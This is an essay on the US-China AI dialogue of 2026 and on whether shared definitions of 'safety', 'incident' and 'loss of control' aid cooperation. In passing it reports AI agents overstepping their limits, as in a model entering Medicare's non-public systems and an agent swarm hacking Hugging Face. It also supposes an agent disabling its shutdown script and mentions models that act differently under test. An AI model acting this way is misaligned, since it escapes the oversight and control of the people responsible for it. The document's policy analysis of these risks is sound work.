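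Accounts of the Beijing summit in May 2026 differ on whether Trump and Xi agreed to start an AI dialogue. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides discussed the idea but did not formalise it. Ten days after the visit, Fudan University credited the summit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", which fits either account. The introduction to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* refers to the "uncertain promise" of newly announced channels for consultation. The safest reading is that the leaders agreed in principle and left the arrangements for later.

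Reuters reported on 21 July that an official AI dialogue was planned, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators said Washington was interested because it feared China was gaining the upper hand in AI. On 8 September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation, or training a model on the output of a stronger one. China called the accusation groundless.

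The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade talks between Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue had been established and might meet again in two months. The Chinese side described the session in trade terms. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed it within "consultations on economic and trade issues". Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called it the first AI dialogue under the economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The qualification matters because the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva.

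So AI moved from the diplomats to the trade negotiators. This probably helped start the talks, because Bessent and He already met regularly and had other things to trade. But it also made officials who mainly handle tariffs responsible for a subject that includes loss of control over AI. When Xi and Trump met at the White House on 24 September, the Chinese participants named in the readout were Cai Qi, Wang Yi and He Lifeng, who deal with Party affairs, diplomacy and the economy. The readout named nobody from the CAC, which would have to tell Chinese developers what to report.

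### What the two governments published in Washington

Xi's state visit lasted from 23 to 25 September. AI is seventh of the eight outcomes in Xinhua's Chinese text. The entry has three short sentences: the two sides agree to establish a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, the next session will be in November, and they agree to establish a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the whole Chinese statement "light on details".

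The American fact sheet has the same three elements, but it gives the date of the next exchange as "by" November, where the Chinese text has "in" November. The difference would matter only in a dispute over a missed deadline.

The Chinese sentences on the dialogue and the channel do not contain *anquan*, and the American sentence about the dialogue mentions "risks and benefits" but not safety. According to Xinhua's Chinese readout, Xi also did not use *anquan* in his remarks on AI on 24 September. He called for joint action against AI being "滥用恶用" (misused or used maliciously) and for people to keep control of the technology. Journalists added the word "safety" in their headlines. ABC News wrote of a "new AI safety channel", and CBS News titled its report *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

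The omission may have been deliberate, although nobody has said so. "Risks" is easier to translate than "safety", and each government can decide for itself what the word covers. The word for benefits is slightly less neutral. Xi spoke of 收益 (*shouyi*), which means gains or returns, but the list of outcomes uses 惠益 (*huiyi*), which treaty translators use for benefits that countries are supposed to share. A Chinese official could cite that word to raise access to chips as one of the "benefits".

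### "Super intelligence"

The governments disagreed openly about another term, "super intelligence". In its fact sheet, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" rather than artificial intelligence. Trump had already used the term at the United Nations that month (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

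The Chinese government did not adopt the term "superintelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, and the Foreign Ministry called the forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Chinese readout of the White House talks quotes Trump as saying that 人工智能, "artificial intelligence", is important for humanity's future, though he may have used that term himself during the talks. The Chinese writers could have used 超级智能 (*chaoji zhineng*), a standard translation of "superintelligence".

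Reporters asked the Foreign Ministry about the discrepancy on 26 September. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a spokesperson said that China took the American position seriously and "respects their choice of the term". The spokesperson added that the parties could talk more "to seek consensus" as AI continued to develop.

The spokesperson politely avoided confirming the American claim but did not deny it either. If both presidents had agreed on the term, there would be no consensus left to seek. Trump may have proposed the term, heard no objection from Xi, and taken that for agreement. The Chinese government could then keep its own vocabulary without calling the White House wrong.

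The dispute changes very little in the short run. Both governments describe the same forum, subject and incident channel, and give about the same time for the next session. American officials also use "SI" for systems that already exist, so they have not limited the talks to future systems. Bessent, for instance, has spoken of incidents involving each country's "SI models".

The name could matter more when somebody has to decide what the agreement covers. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task. An American official who applied that meaning would not count a deepfake made with a cheap model as an "SI incident", and might not count a hospital's faulty diagnostic system either. China's term covers both. Each side has published its own term, so each could cite an official text to support its reading.

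The term also raises different expectations about the purpose of the talks. A government that negotiates about "super intelligence" seems to accept that machines may surpass people, which is the premise of most worries about loss of control. That might have been useful to the scientists in both countries who share those worries. But Trump seems to use the word mainly as praise for the technology, and he said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The new name is therefore not good evidence that Washington had become more concerned about safety than Beijing.

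The White House announced an agreement between the two leaders, and within a day China described it as one side's choice. The phrase "both sides agreed" is reliable only if it appears in both governments' readouts, as was also true of "strategic stability" in May.

### What counts as an incident

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the Washington summit, and the one that depends most on a definition. The governments agreed to establish it but did not publish what would trigger it, who would staff it, or what a government should do when it receives a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, writes that some have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it.

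In New York on 20 September, Bessent said the United States had initially suggested a threshold of sorts, a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. He did not explain how the system would work. The published agreement on the channel, five days later, does not contain the words "national security".

This omission may have been an improvement. To an American official, the phrase suggests attacks on power grids or military networks, and would exclude most of what goes wrong with chatbots. China's holistic national security concept also covers ideology, culture and the economy, so a threshold that looked high in English could have excluded very little in Chinese. Still, the omission only removed one bad definition, and the two governments did not publish another.

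The Chinese word for "incident" is equally ambiguous. 事件 (*shijian*) means an event or incident of any kind, whereas 事故 (*shigu*) would have meant an accident. The channel can therefore carry warnings about both attacks and malfunctions, which is sensible because a government may not know at first which has occurred. But Chinese officials already use *shijian* broadly. The CAC's 2017 emergency plan for cybersecurity incidents (网络安全事件) includes a category for prohibited content that spreads online. If China applied that classification to AI, a chatbot's answer about Taiwan could count as an incident if it went viral.

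Bessent narrowed the American account on 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), he said that either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a "serious" incident involving "its" models. "Its" most naturally means the notifying government's own models. On that reading, the channel would not obviously cover a country that finds the other side's model inside its networks and wants an explanation, although officials would probably be most anxious to make that call.

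| Description of the channel | Which incidents | What should follow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bessent's proposal, 20 September | Those that could threaten national security | Notification, no details |
| White House, 25 September | "SI incidents" | Communication, no details |
| Xinhua, 26 September | AI-related incidents (人工智能事件) | Communication, no details |
| Bessent, 10 November | Serious ones involving a country's own models | Swift notification |

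Two incidents from the summer of 2026 show how much these differences could matter. In June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of a statistics service of Australia's public health insurer, Medicare. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached patients' records. In July, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers from many countries, including China, share AI models.

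Washington could reasonably say that neither incident threatened Chinese national security, so under Bessent's September wording it would have had nothing to report. Under his November wording, it would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, because American models were responsible and the attack was plainly serious. The Australian case is harder to classify, because it was minor if seriousness depends on the damage, but China would want to know about it if seriousness depends on what the model's behaviour shows about the developer's control. Chinese developers also train agents and could have the same problem.

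In both cases the company was better placed than the government to know what had happened. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, pointed out that the plan left out the private sector. Unless developers had to inform their own governments, a good definition of "incident" would only help officials decide what to pass on if they happened to hear about it.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University's CISS was more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that the channel could become the first US–China mechanism designed for AI crises, and that the two governments could use it without trusting each other, as long as they recognised that both are vulnerable. He thought it would need designated contacts, a protocol for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. The contacts and emergency procedures have little to do with vocabulary.

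Crisis communication between the US and China has failed before. After American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts, although nobody disputed that an embassy had been bombed. A shared definition of an AI incident would therefore not guarantee that officials respond to each other. It might make it harder to justify not calling, though, and AI incidents will often be less obvious than a bombing. According to EconoTimes' summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria a technical failure could look like an attack.

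It's also unclear whether the two governments would use this channel or their militaries' planned crisis communication to report an AI-driven cyberattack that began in a military unit. The publicly known preparations for the AI channel involved Bessent's Treasury and He Lifeng's trade team, and either might reasonably assume that the generals were handling such an incident.

### Three versions of the November agenda

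The clearest public demand for definitions came from the Chinese side. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, published an agenda for the November round after the Washington summit, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"). The agenda is not an official position, but Yuyuan Tantian said people involved in the Chinese negotiations had told it that time was short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

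Yuyuan Tantian saw three directions for the talks. The first is a common way to classify and grade AI risks. The two sides need to agree on what counts as a "major risk" (重大风险) and which model behaviours count as "serious loss of control" (严重失控). Yuyuan Tantian admitted that these questions look basic but argued that the two countries cannot coordinate later if they define "major risk" differently.

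The second direction is incident reporting. They wanted rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that does not report. They argued that without reports, nobody builds up the record of cases needed to learn how the risks develop. The third is to include AI in wider exchanges in which China takes a full part and more countries have a say.

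The writers' examples of incidents were models that escape or slip out of human control, which an English-speaking researcher would put at the centre of "AI safety" in the narrow sense. They mentioned deepfakes only under the third heading, as a possible threat to social trust, and did not mention political content. If these examples reflect what Chinese negotiators want to discuss, China's broad domestic definition of *anquan* has not stopped them from choosing a narrow subject for international talks.

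One article is limited evidence, and other state media had different priorities. *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) ("Jointly promoting the healthy and orderly development of AI worldwide"), a commentary from China Economic Net, welcomed the same dialogue but listed the spreading risks as false information, privacy leaks, algorithmic bias and malicious misuse. It mentioned human control as a general principle, without suggesting that models had begun to violate it. A negotiator working from this list would arrive in November with quite different cases.

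A government might also ask for definitions first to delay having to report anything, since agreeing on categories can take years, as it did with "information security" at the UN. That explanation is less likely here because Yuyuan Tantian, in its second point, also wanted deadlines and consequences. It also quoted Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who suggested that his state could move first because the federal government might be slow. California can't run a crisis channel with Beijing, but it could perhaps test reporting rules on the companies that matter most.

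Bessent gave the American version on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. The dialogue was also meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". EconoTimes noted that China's public summary did not list these areas.

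The two agendas overlap more than their vocabulary suggests. Officials who compare tests have to say what the tests look for, and a test for whether a model resists shutdown contains a working definition of one kind of loss of control. Bessent's approach could therefore reach some of Yuyuan Tantian's definitions without negotiating over words. But the result would be less binding, because an exchange of best practices leaves each country free to ignore what it hears, whereas the Chinese article called for constraints on what governments must report.

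Washington has ruled out going much further in that direction. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science and technology office, wrote after the September summit that the United States was committed to dialogue, but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and he rejected "a globalist scheme of control". He had taken the same position in New Delhi and was now applying it to talks with a single country.

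Kratsios's objection clearly applies to Yuyuan Tantian's third point, which would bring in other countries. It is harder to say whether it applies to the first two. A bilateral list of reportable incidents is not global governance in any usual sense, and two nuclear powers can agree to warn each other without creating an institution. But penalties for failing to report would require someone to decide whether a country had failed to report, and Kratsios would probably see that as a first step toward global governance.

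### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug at the airport and a friendly meeting, but little visible progress on technology.

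The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's "safety risks" and to ensure that it "always remains under human control". This sentence reports Xi's view rather than an agreement, whereas elsewhere the readout says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for strategic stability. The readout does not mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel or military AI.

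The American account was quite different. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed "that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He called the agreement very important and said competition over AI would not affect it.

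If Bessent is right, this is the largest step since Lima, because it extends the principle of human control from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. But his description varies in scope. He first said "any military decisions", then that the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The first version would prevent a drone from choosing its own target, while the last would allow it as long as a person had ordered the wider operation.

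"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the Lima commitment uses. A soldier who watches a screen while software selects and attacks targets is involved in some sense. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

The readout and the interview do not contradict each other. "Always remains under human control" could cover weapons, and the Chinese government may have preferred not to announce a limit on its own armed forces. Xi may instead have made a general remark about human control that Bessent took as a military agreement. This second possibility deserves some weight, because eight weeks earlier the White House had announced an agreement on "super intelligence" that China then described as America's own choice. In Lima, both governments put the nuclear commitment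 in writing, but they have not both done so for the Shenzhen commitment, which so far rests on an American account of a conversation.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This claim has even less support than the previous one. The Chinese readout does not mention guardrails, and the Reuters report says that Bessent's military agreement includes "other safeguards" but doesn't list any. BigGo Finance also says that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it, which is easy to believe.

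By 17 November, the governments had not announced a date for the November round of the dialogue, according to EconoTimes. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue, but neither his interview nor the Chinese readout describes a session. There is no known published report of the round or announcement of its postponement.

The round may have taken place without a public announcement. The Board of Trade, another body that the two governments set up in 2026, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's Commerce Ministry did not announce it until six days later. If officials did meet on AI in November, they have not told the public, or the companies that would have to report incidents, what they decided counts as one. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

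## Whether shared definitions would help cooperation

Yuyuan Tantian wanted the November talks to begin with definitions. Others have already tried to agree on terms. The five official nuclear powers have a joint glossary, Russian and American experts wrote one for cyber conflict, and American and Chinese scholars have published definitions of AI terms since 2024.

### Three glossaries

The nuclear glossary began with a committee of American and Chinese researchers, which published about 1,000 nuclear security terms in 2008. The US National Academies credit that work with leading to a government version. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States, the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (the P5), set up a working group in 2011, which China coordinated. China's UN mission submitted the first edition of the government glossary on behalf of all five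 in a *Note verbale dated 4 May 2015*.

The second edition of the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2022) gives each definition in English, Chinese, French and Russian. It has no legal status and commits nobody to a position in later negotiations. Even the foreword differs between languages, giving 60 as the number of new terms in the English, French and Russian versions but as the total number of entries in the Chinese version.

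The working group also had to deal with the terms "safety" and "security". It copied its definition of nuclear safety (核安全) from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It used the separate Chinese word for nuclear security, 核安保, only as a section heading, and defined four narrower terms there, including those for a device that spreads radioactive material and the theft of such material. Russian, like Chinese, has one everyday noun for safety and security, so the Russian text adds the word "physical" for security. Having one noun for both is evidently not much of an obstacle when governments can borrow an accepted definition, but China and the United States have no such definition for AI safety.

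Hoell and Persbo (2020) report in *Overcoming disunity* that the first edition of the P5 glossary disappointed some countries without nuclear weapons, because the P5 had borrowed so many definitions and left out disarmament terms. One critic called the work "adding insult to injury". A P5 official replied that the five had reaffirmed older definitions by adopting them. Both have a point, since borrowing is probably the easiest way to agree but works best for terms that nobody disputes.

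The cyber project's vocabulary was more disputed. In April 2011 the EastWest Institute, an American think tank, and an institute at Moscow State University published 20 agreed terms. Karl Rauscher, who led the American side, said that Russians and Americans had never before "really agreed" on such terms, according to the EastWest Institute's *Russia-U.S. Bilateral on Cybersecurity*. His Russian counterpart, Valery Yaschenko, told the EastWest Institute that they had started with words containing "cyber", such as "cyber attack". This let them put off defining "information security", the broader term that Russia and the West were disputing at the UN.

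The US-Russian dictionary's definitions were rather neutral. It defined cyberspace, for example, as "an electronic medium" for information, according to Route Fifty's *US-Russian dictionary defines cyber war, other concepts* (2011). The EastWest Institute's *Critical Terminology Foundations 2* (2014) added 20 more terms on 21 March 2014, three days after Russia annexed Crimea.

The AI glossaries come from a Track II dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's CISS have held since October 2019. The two sides had met 14 times by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Early on, the participants found that they could not understand each other's views precisely without shared definitions, as Brookings (2025) recounted at a public event.

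The two teams published separate definitions, first in August 2024, rather than a joint glossary, so that each could see what the other meant. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they exchanged 20 AI risk terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Parallel glossaries are easier to finish than joint ones because nobody has to give way, and they leave the disagreements visible. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention, even if an operator could override it. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) adopts a Chinese government distinction between "acceptable" and "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. An unacceptable one has at least five features,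 including that nobody can stop it once it is active. A drone that selects and attacks targets on its own but has an off switch is therefore an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but not an unacceptable one under the Chinese definition. This difference would matter if the two governments ever wrote down the military agreement that Bessent described after Shenzhen.

None of these definitions binds officials. By January 2026, the American team had defined "strategic stability" as a condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force. Four months later, Trump and Xi agreed on the same phrase in Beijing, but their governments explained it in terms of trade, Taiwan and respect.

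### "Loss of control" in two versions

The two teams' entries on loss of control show how much parallel definitions can achieve. Tsinghua CISS published its entry on 20 January 2026. The American team added a term to its glossary the same day, presumably its own entry on loss of control.

The American entry describes a situation in which people "are unable to direct or oversee an AI system". It mentions misalignment and a system's capacity for deception, self-improvement and self-replication as possible causes. The Chinese entry is wider because it also includes a system that merely fails to operate in line with human objectives.

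In the earlier example of an agent that breaks into another company's computers, the developer might notice and shut it down within minutes. The Chinese definition would cover this because nobody intended the break-in. The American one probably wouldn't, because people could still direct the system once they checked on it. If the agent disables its shutdown script and keeps working, both definitions apply. The teams therefore agree about systems that people cannot oversee but differ about systems that misbehave and can still be stopped.

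Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote the Chinese entry, also suggested borrowing two tests from international law, as Tsinghua CISS explains. Courts use them to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it organises, coordinates or plans the group's military actions as well as funding or equipping it. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Under these tests, the developer in the example would have had overall control of its AI agent but not effective control of the break-in. The tests were designed to establish who is responsible, not whether anyone can stop the system, but they might help two governments decide who has to report.

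### Naming events instead of the field

Negotiators can also leave "AI safety" undefined and list the things they want to prevent. Chinese and Western scientists did this in Beijing in March 2024, at one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao were among those who signed a statement with five red lines.

| Red line | What it rules out | What the wording leaves open |
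| --- | --- | --- |
| Replication or improvement | An AI system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | How much a person has to do to count as assisting |
| Power-seeking | Actions that unduly increase the system's power and influence | What is "undue" |
| Weapons | Substantially helping someone design weapons of mass destruction, or violating the biological or chemical weapons conventions | Helping compared with what, such as a search engine |
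| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | How much money is "serious" |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four lines | How often is "consistently" |

The scientists therefore avoided the argument over *anquan* but left other wording open to dispute. None of the five lines includes a number, so they are closer to categories than to thresholds. The line on cyberattacks covers what a system can do, whether or not it has done it, so some models had probably crossed it by the summer of 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face.

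In the Singapore Consensus of May 2025, more than 100 researchers, including some from Tsinghua, sorted technical safety research into three areas: assessing risks, developing systems that are trustworthy from the start, and controlling systems after deployment through monitoring and intervention. They argued that rivals can share some of this work without giving up an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share information about accidents. Agreement was probably possible because a list of research areas requires little of governments and leaves aside the question of what they must forbid.

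Joint tests require more precision, because the testers have to decide which answers count as failures. In 2025 a network of government AI institutes tested two models in ten languages, including Mandarin, on privacy violations, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property breaches, and resistance to users' attempts to get around safeguards. China was not a member, so the testers decided which Mandarin answers counted as failures without the Chinese government. The network later replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and its members could go on testing without agreeing on what "safety" means.

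Severity scales deal with the word "serious". The usual model is the nuclear event scale, which runs from 0 to 7, with levels 1 to 3 for incidents and 4 to 7 for accidents. For AI, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, has proposed four categories:

- An **AI hazard** could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so yet.
- An **AI incident** has injured people, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights, or harmed property, communities or the environment.
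- A **serious AI incident** has caused a death or comparably grave harm of one of these kinds.
- An **AI disaster** disrupts a community or society so badly that it may be unable to cope on its own.

The first category is useful because it covers near misses. The OpenAI model's intrusion into the Australian Medicare service would be at least a hazard. But the list includes violations of human rights, which Chinese and American officials would assess differently.

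Numerical thresholds help only if the parties choose similar ones. The American team in the Track II dialogue defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of permanently harming at least 20 percent of a country's population, which in the United States is almost 70 million people, or of making half the country's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses the same term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Both definitions are American and were written in English within about a year of each other, but their thresholds for people harmed differ by a factor of more than a million.

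### What blocks cooperation

Some people who have taken part in or studied the talks think that differing definitions are themselves an obstacle. They can point to the 2024 talks in Geneva, which the former White House official Ryan Hass called "shambolic" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) because each side came with different expectations about the agenda. Before those talks, Brookings' *A roadmap for a US-China AI dialogue* warned that the problem to be discussed was "not widely agreed on between or even within the two countries". After Biden and Xi met in 2023, the White House said they had affirmed the need to "improve AI safety", while Xinhua wrote more cautiously of setting up a dialogue.

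Qi Haotian of Peking University makes the related argument that when actors judge the level of a risk differently, they become unequally willing to cooperate and take unequal precautions, which makes friction more likely. This is a good reason to compare risk assessments, but shared definitions would not accomplish that. Two officials can define loss of control the same way and still disagree about whether it will happen in two years or never. Hass's proposed remedy for Geneva was also diplomatic preparation rather than shared definitions.

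A second view is that rivalry and mistrust are the real obstacle to cooperation and cause the disputes over definitions. David Edelman, Hass's colleague in the Track II dialogue, said that the two governments do not trust each other on AI and talk because it serves both their interests. Dong Ting of Tsinghua's CISS argues that uncertainty about which risk is greatest turns risk assessment into "strategic gamesmanship". In her account, the American emphasis on frontier models makes American companies both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it, while China presents AI safety as a global public good. If she is right, each government prefers a definition that suits its industry and diplomacy, and better translation will not change that preference.

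Even supporters of talks can give the other side reasons for suspicion. In July 2026, the former American diplomat Jeannette Chu defended the dialogue as a way to see where Chinese AI was going. She asked whether Washington wanted to lose the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). A Chinese official who read her remarks would have a good reason to say as little as possible about incidents.

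Beijing's main complaint is that Washington overstretches the concept of national security (泛化国家安全, *fanhua guojia anquan*) to hold back China's development. Xiao Qian, who leads much of the Chinese side's Track II work, writes more mildly that "excessive securitisation of technology" can deepen mistrust, and that export controls and investment restrictions increasingly rest on national security arguments. China's own doctrine puts culture and the economy under national security, which makes the complaint awkward, but it still identifies a real obstacle. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and would very likely have done so even if the two sides had agreed on a definition of "security".

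American critics have two objections of their own. One is that by negotiating about "AI safety" with a government that censors chatbots in its name, Washington would help to legitimise the censorship. This is a strong argument against an agreement that uses the general phrase, but it is weak if the agreement lists specific events instead. A promise to report AI agents that break into foreign computers, for example, would give the CAC nothing to cite in support of its content rules. The other objection, which Michael Kratsios has made repeatedly, is that talks could drift towards global control of AI. Precise terms do not answer this objection and may strengthen it, because outsiders can more easily judge whether a country has met an exact duty.

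A third view is that the two countries already share enough concerns to act. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS separates competition over chips and models from shared risks, including AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over agents. Edelman lists nearly the same risks but concentrates on terrorists and other non-state groups. A CISS report of March 2026 on such groups followed discussions with Brookings in Munich. Experts in another Track II group, which covers AI and chips, also published an agreement, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025).

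The list is persuasive partly because it avoids the hardest cases. Both governments can oppose bioterrorism without giving anything up, but both employ hackers, and neither has offered to stop using AI for espionage. Comparing tests for biological misuse would also require each government to show a rival which questions it considers dangerous. Within the core, their interests are closest on loss of control, but the two glossaries still define it differently.

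Supporters of this view mostly propose small steps. At a Brookings event in October 2026, Kyle Chan suggested "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, starting with what is already public, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Matt Sheehan wanted technical exchanges on how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test, and on how to build test environments that reliably contain them. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a template because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the necessary data. He thought standards and guidelines were more realistic.

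### Did the terms come first?

The nuclear powers' experience suggests that definitions may not be the main obstacle to cooperation. In 2009, when the P5 agreed to write their glossary, France, Britain and the United States were also ready to respond jointly to nuclear weapons accidents, but China and Russia were not. BASIC (2015) knew of no work on the idea since then. Joint accident response made no progress while the glossary did, even though "accident" is a fairly clear word. Relations worsened after the glossary's first edition came out, and the P5 held no formal conference in 2017 or 2018.

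Precise terms look more useful in the older treaties between Washington and Moscow. The P5 official whom Hoell and Persbo interviewed said the idea of a glossary came from those treaty negotiations. But the two governments had already decided they wanted limits on their missiles, and they worked out what counted as a missile or a launcher as part of the bargain.

In cyber policy, Russia and the United States agreed on some definitions first, but their cooperation then rose and fell with the political relationship while the definitions stayed the same. Gady and Austin, in *Russia, The United States, And Cyber Diplomacy*, found that the two countries had been unable to reach a common understanding on most aspects of cybersecurity. Experts from both countries agreed on their first 20 terms in 2011, and in 2013 Presidents Obama and Putin set up a hotline for cyber incidents. The shared terms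 may have helped a little. But Washington suspended the related working group after Russia annexed Crimea, just as the second list of terms appeared. In 2021, after a summit between Presidents Biden and Putin, the two countries submitted a joint draft resolution on cybersecurity to the UN (Digital Watch, *Cyber detente and the Biden-Putin Summit*, 2021), three months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

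American and Russian experts writing for the Belfer Center similarly blamed mistrust, misunderstanding and very different approaches for the lack of a binding cyber agreement, but still wanted the two sides to clarify their terms as much as possible.

The clearest AI case is the promise Biden and Xi made in Lima in November 2024 to keep people in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. They made it while American and Chinese Track II experts still defined "meaningful human control" differently. The experts had agreed on the principle by April, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, four months before they published any definitions. The American glossary entry requires informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. The Chinese team wrote that the phrase was not an official military term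 and took it to mean that a person confirms the critical steps, such as verifying the target.

This record fits the second view of what blocks cooperation better than the first. It also suggests that the third view is right about where to begin, since governments have agreed on specific acts without agreeing on how to define the wider field. Definitions matter more once a government must report something, but even then they can be settled later than Yuyuan Tantian proposed.

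Governments adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents only five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986, and China and the United States both joined it. It requires a state to report an accident that releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the material could cross a border and be significant for another country's radiological safety. The convention sets no numerical threshold for significance. In 1990, more than three years after the duty to report took effect, the IAEA and its partners introduced a seven-level scale for rating nuclear events, mainly to explain them to the public.
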